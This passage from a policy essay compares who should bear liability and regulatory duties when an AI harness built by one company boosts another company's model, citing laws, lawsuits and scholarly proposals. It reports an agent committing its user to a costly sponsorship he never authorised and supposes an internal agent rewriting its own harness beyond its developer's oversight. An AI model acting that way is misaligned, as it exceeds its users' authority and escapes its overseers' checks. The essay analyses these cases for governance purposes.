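Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI comes closer to the example. It alleges negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and cites a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a deadly shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. A court may have to decide whether a model's maker is responsible when a user commits a crime. It would not have to consider a separate harness builder, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product.

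### Who owes what in the example

The table assumes that A trained its model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and has revenue above $500 million, and that B trained no model.

| Rule | A, which trained the model | B, which published the harness | C, which ran the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's life; report serious incidents | No duties as a model provider; few as a system provider, because the tool is not on the high-risk list | Few duties |
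| EU Code of Practice | If it signed, consider foreseeable harnesses | Nothing | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and release reports; report critical incidents, probably not this one | Nothing | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster reporting | Nothing | Nothing |
| White House accord | If it signed, internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, all voluntary | Nothing | Nothing |
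| Negligence | Possibly compensation, if it failed to guard against foreseeable misuse | Possibly compensation, with foreseeability easier to prove | Compensation for deliberate harm |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Possibly compensation to individuals, if the model is defective and came out after December 9, 2026 | The same for a commercial harness; nothing for a noncommercial open-source one | Nothing, unless it also supplies the product |
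| Criminal law | Normally nothing without intent to help | Normally nothing without intent to help | Prosecution for computer crime |

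## Whom liability and oversight should target

In the photo storage example, current law places most duties on company A, which trained the model, and very few on company B, whose harness doubled the share of flaws the model could find. Some legal scholars and policy researchers think it is mostly enough to hold C, the attacker, responsible. Others would ask more of A, B, or any company big enough to build frontier AI. There is also a case for focusing on making services like this one harder to break into.

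Four questions help in comparing these proposals:

- Who could have foreseen how much the harness would add?
- Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?
- Whom can victims or regulators find, and can that party pay?
- What do people lose if the rule also burdens builders who do no harm?

The answers often point to different parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, yet they customize the model for the settings where harm occurs.

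Being hard to find or short of money can also remove the incentive to be careful. Take the ownership check described earlier, which costs B $200,000 and cuts the chance of a $50 million loss from 2% to 1%. Suppose the law makes B pay for any such loss, careless or not. Let w be the most that B can pay and q the chance that victims identify B and win. In the earlier notation, B saves money by adding the check only if

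$$k < q\,(p_0-p_1)\,\min(L,\,w)$$

If victims are sure to win and B can pay in full, the right-hand side is $500,000 and B adds the check. If B has only $1 million, the right-hand side falls to $10,000. If victims would also identify B only one time in 20, it falls to $500, and B has almost no financial reason to add the check.

### Is it enough to hold users responsible?

C chose the target and knew the purpose. Punishing C requires no new law and leaves honest builders alone. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends a similar view for everyday use of agents, in which the user has the final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain of services, and a provider cannot avoid responsibility for serious bugs.

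This works well when the user intends the harm and the police can find them, but badly when an agent does something its user didn't expect. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported on Sebastian Heyneman, who had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay that, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

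In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor. The client sets the goal, the contractor chooses the means, and the client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Software cannot pay damages, so Yao would hold responsible whoever built or deployed the agent without spending limits or a confirmation step. A user who had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts would share that responsibility.

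Courts and legislatures have already rejected some defenses that would leave all responsibility with the user. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check the summaries themselves. According to Yao, California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defense. The law would probably cover B.

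Yao also proposes a standard of care for agents. An agent should describe any irreversible, costly or legally binding action and get approval before taking it. It should show its sources and its uncertainty, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that reveal tampering. Nearly all of this can be implemented in harness code, so B can usually prevent accidents like the one in Davos more cheaply than A. However, Yao often writes of "the developer" without distinguishing between A and B.

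A Lawfare article argues on economic grounds that the producer of an agent or system should be held responsible, because the producer is the "least cost avoider," the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, and can spread the cost through its prices. But the article's examples include training data, which only A controls, and safeguards, which A and B can each add. When two companies make the product, the argument has to be applied to each safeguard separately.

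Few of these scholars think lawsuits are enough. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives a qualified defense of negligence law but concludes that regulation before any harm occurs is "urgently required." *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes changing liability law so that companies are liable for what their systems do. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes different liability rules for different kinds of AI harm and considers which of these risks insurers would cover.

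### Duties on the model's developer

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another organization's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by building software around it. B is therefore a downstream developer, and A is the upstream one.

They would start with A, the upstream developer. Upstream developers are few and well funded, and many already do some of what a regulator might require. A can test its model with likely modifications, leave a safety margin, vet customers, monitor use and warn builders about risky changes. There are far more downstream developers. Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organizations to more than 18,000 during 2023. A small company may also know too little about the model to tell whether its changes have made the model more dangerous.

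Williams and colleagues accept that A cannot predict every modification, and that many of these duties are impractical once A has published the weights. A might also forbid useful modifications out of caution. This could benefit A commercially if it sells its own harness, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

For B, they prefer to start with voluntary guidance to report incidents, keep the model's documentation up to date and, before deploying any change that might have raised the risk, assess that change. The guidance could have some force even without a penalty, because a court might consult it when deciding whether B took reasonable care. They also suggest clarifying how tort law, the law of compensation for harm, applies to downstream developers, but note that tort law develops slowly and that victims often lack the information to prove their case.

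They described verifiable cases of concrete harm by downstream developers as "surprisingly scarce" and recommended watching for more before regulating. The month after their article came out, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign described earlier. The attackers in that campaign built the harness themselves, and a registration rule would hardly have stopped a state-sponsored group. The campaign is a reason to prepare for dangerous harnesses, but it gives little reason to impose paperwork on honest builders.

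### Duties that begin with a dangerous gain

Williams and colleagues also sketch a narrower rule, in case guidance and upstream duties prove insufficient. A downstream developer would have duties only if the original model is already regulated and at least one of two further conditions holds:

1. The developer knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards.
2. The developer has other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk.

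Evidence for the second condition could be an explicit warning from the upstream developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computation. A developer covered by the rule would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable, perhaps by adding safeguards or restricting where the system runs.

A harness would almost never trigger the computation test. Williams and colleagues suggest the test might start at 10% of the threshold for regulating the original model. With the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, that would be 10²⁴, about 1,700 times what the harness search in the previous section used. The rule would have to rely on warnings and measured gains instead.

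The measured gain from a new harness depends on the baseline. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GLM 5.1 scored 19.3% with a clumsy connection and 71.2% with a working one. A new harness that scored 75% would have been an improvement of about 56 points over the first but only about 4 over the second. Regulators could reduce disputes about the size of a gain by naming a public harness as the standard comparison.

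They would also need enough tasks. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 40% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 390 tasks for each harness if the two harnesses get different tasks and one attempt at each. AISI's set of short hacking tasks has 70. Giving both harnesses the same tasks would reduce the number needed, but tests of dangerous skills are hard to write and have to stay secret, so a small company is unlikely to have them.

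A builder who has duties only after finding a danger may also prefer not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise this problem in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for rules that apply when a developer's own model shows dangerous properties, and it applies equally to harnesses. A or a government laboratory could do the testing instead, and B's duties would start when it received a warning. This would work for a product B can withdraw or change, but the warning would come too late for code that thousands of people have already copied.

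Regulation also should not depend only on the size of the gain. A harness that triples the abilities of a very weak model may be harmless, while a small improvement to a model just below a danger threshold may be harmful. Requiring that the original model already be regulated excludes most of the harmless cases, but it also excludes a modest model that a harness has made dangerous, a possibility Williams and colleagues acknowledge. A better rule would apply when the model and harness together cross the threshold.

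### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these measurements by regulating the organization. Their example is a rule covering anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general AI. They argue that a model is a poor target for regulation because a system's abilities now also depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the training threshold in a bill California was considering that year.

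They compare AI companies to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug maker's actions seldom make a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory. A frozen model inside a changing harness is more like the bank's product.

A company can also create a risk that none of its models poses alone. Suppose it has a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Testing each separately might reveal little risk, but a harness that lets the agent query the weaker model could be dangerous. Regulating the company would cover the combined system.

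In one version of the proposal, a covered company would regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it found in its models and systems. It would also disclose major decisions likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, including putting an existing model into a new system. These duties would therefore not depend on whether a revised harness counts as a "new model."

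Courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one if a company tries to split its spending among subsidiaries. A more serious problem is that the rule leaves out everyone below the spending threshold. The GEPA prompt searches described earlier, for example, cost $86 in total. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they don't have a very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. If such systems became common, the two would expect some risks to remain specific to the largest companies and would want heavy public investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

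### Several layers at once

Goemans and colleagues would keep the existing rules for models and supplement them with new ones. They think a company whose product is much more capable than the underlying model should take on some of the safety work, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. This applies most to products for coding, cybersecurity and AI research. A language-learning app would have no new duties, because it does not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. They admit that it is difficult to pick out the few important products among so many.

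A company could require an extra review whenever a new harness gives a model an unexpected ability. Such reviews can become a formality, and licensing requirements could protect established companies from competition. Rules for agents would limit what each agent may access and require it to carry a traceable identifier. Monitoring by cloud companies would add some protection, within the limits described earlier.

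Tracing responsibility matters most when one company's agent hands work to another's. Srinivasan (2026) argues that most liability proposals assume a single agent, and that lawmakers should require tools for tracing responsibility before courts have to improvise. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that without such tools, ordinary legal procedures could not follow the evidence back to a responsible person or company. It also warns that strict liability (liability without fault) would discourage companies from using agents unless they could insure against it.

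An identifier helps only if the agent's operator keeps it switched on, so it will identify businesses much more reliably than criminals. Critics could also object that there are too few experts to support five kinds of rule. Goemans and colleagues concede that some of these measures may prove unworkable, but argue that it is better to find out before model-level rules have clearly failed. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if other companies took on some of the duties. Still, the experiments with harnesses support their basic claim that the model's developer cannot foresee everything.

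### Making attacks less harmful

Every proposal so far requires finding the right party in time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, "the most neglected component" of defense and want it to become central.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to AI depends on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a cheaper way to train models, the restriction fails all at once. Resilience instead spreads protection across many places. In biology, for example, an attacker still needs materials and equipment, so suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders whether or not the customer used AI.

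Kapoor and Narayanan cite as precedent the automatic tools that have searched software for flaws for years, far faster than any person could. These tools were free to everyone, including attackers, and became a standard part of defense. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions were painful, since for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They want investment in AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond tech companies' products.

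Resilience works even against a harness that nobody knows about, and it leaves builders free to experiment. But if it replaced liability altogether, B would have no reason to add even a cheap safeguard, and the photo service and its customers would bear the losses from everyone else's mistakes. Resilience also depends on thousands of separate organizations, many short of money and staff. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments underinvest in it partly because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, while ordering a few AI companies to act is much easier. Restrictions that delay wide access by some months can still help if defenders use the time.

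### Three cases

Three example harnesses make the proposals easier to judge. In the first, B sells its flaw-finding harness as an online service that runs on A's hosted model. In the second, someone posts a similar harness under a false name, and criminals use it with a downloaded model. In the third, A runs an agent internally that rewrites its own harness.

| Target | Commercial harness, hosted model | Anonymous harness, downloaded model | Self-rewriting agent in a large company |
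|---|---|---|---|
| User | Liable for deliberate misuse, if found | Liable, but often hard to find | The company itself |
| Harness builder | Best placed to prevent misuse | Unknown, and probably unable to pay | The company itself |
| Model's developer | Can monitor, warn and cut off access | Can do little after release | The company itself |
| Large companies, through special rules | Covers A, but probably not B | Covers the model's developer only if it is large and within reach | Best target, if its records are reliable |
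| Society's defenses | A useful backup | The main protection after release | Can limit damage outside the company |

Suppose company B sells a harness that runs on company A's model. B is identifiable and has customers and revenue. It also controls the service, so no one else can remove its ownership check. A can see the requests that reach its model and can stop serving B. It is natural for B to be responsible for its customers and controls, and for A to test the model with good harnesses and warn B if the combination looks dangerous. Their contract can require B to cooperate.

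B may still be too poor to pay for a large loss. Compulsory insurance could help. Using the earlier figures, an insurer that covered the whole $50 million would have to charge at least $1 million without the ownership check and $500,000 with it, so B would have a reason to spend $200,000 on the check. The insurer would have to verify that the check works. But even a $500,000 premium could put a small company out of business, so the requirement should apply only to harnesses that create a serious risk, which again raises the problem of measuring the gain.

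When a harness is released anonymously, the law has almost no one it can effectively target. The builder has no known address, and anyone can delete the safeguards in the code. A criminal who uses the harness may be abroad. A site that hosts the code can take it down but can't remove copies elsewhere. A cloud company might notice something suspicious if the criminal rents its computers, but a small enough model can run without rented computers.

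That leaves the model's developer, which could have tested the model with a strong harness before releasing the weights and left a safety margin. A developer that skipped this step might reasonably have to pay for some of the harm. Making it pay for harm from every later use would be much harsher, because it would have to estimate the cost of harm from harnesses that nobody has invented yet. Many developers would probably stop releasing weights, and honest users would lose the privacy and independence that open models give them. A rule in one country might also achieve little if the best open models come from another, and many now come from China. Once the weights and the harness are both public, most of the protection has to come from software updates and other defenses.

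Suppose that A's agent improves the tools in its own harness overnight, and by morning it can complete engineering tasks that it failed the day before. A has released nothing, so rules that apply at release do not require a new test. No customer has used the new version, and if nobody has suffered a loss, nobody can sue. But A is easy to find, can pay for safeguards, and controls the model, the harness and the computers. Rules for large companies therefore fit this case far better than the alternatives, and they would not burden small builders.

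The proposed disclosure rule would still need an adjustment. Between its regular reports, a company would have to disclose major decisions likely to increase capability, but nobody at A decided to make this change. The law could treat A's permission for the agent to rewrite itself as the decision. A would then have to explain in advance what the agent may change, which tests A will repeat and who can stop the agent.

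If the agent later harmed an outsider, A could not reasonably blame the software. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper argue that liability must ultimately attach to people or organizations. Yao would also let a court assume the worst if the company that controlled the logs cannot produce complete ones. That rule would give A a good reason to keep proper records, but it helps only after someone has sued. To catch a dangerous change earlier, regulators would need regular access to logs that the agent cannot edit and to the results of new tests.
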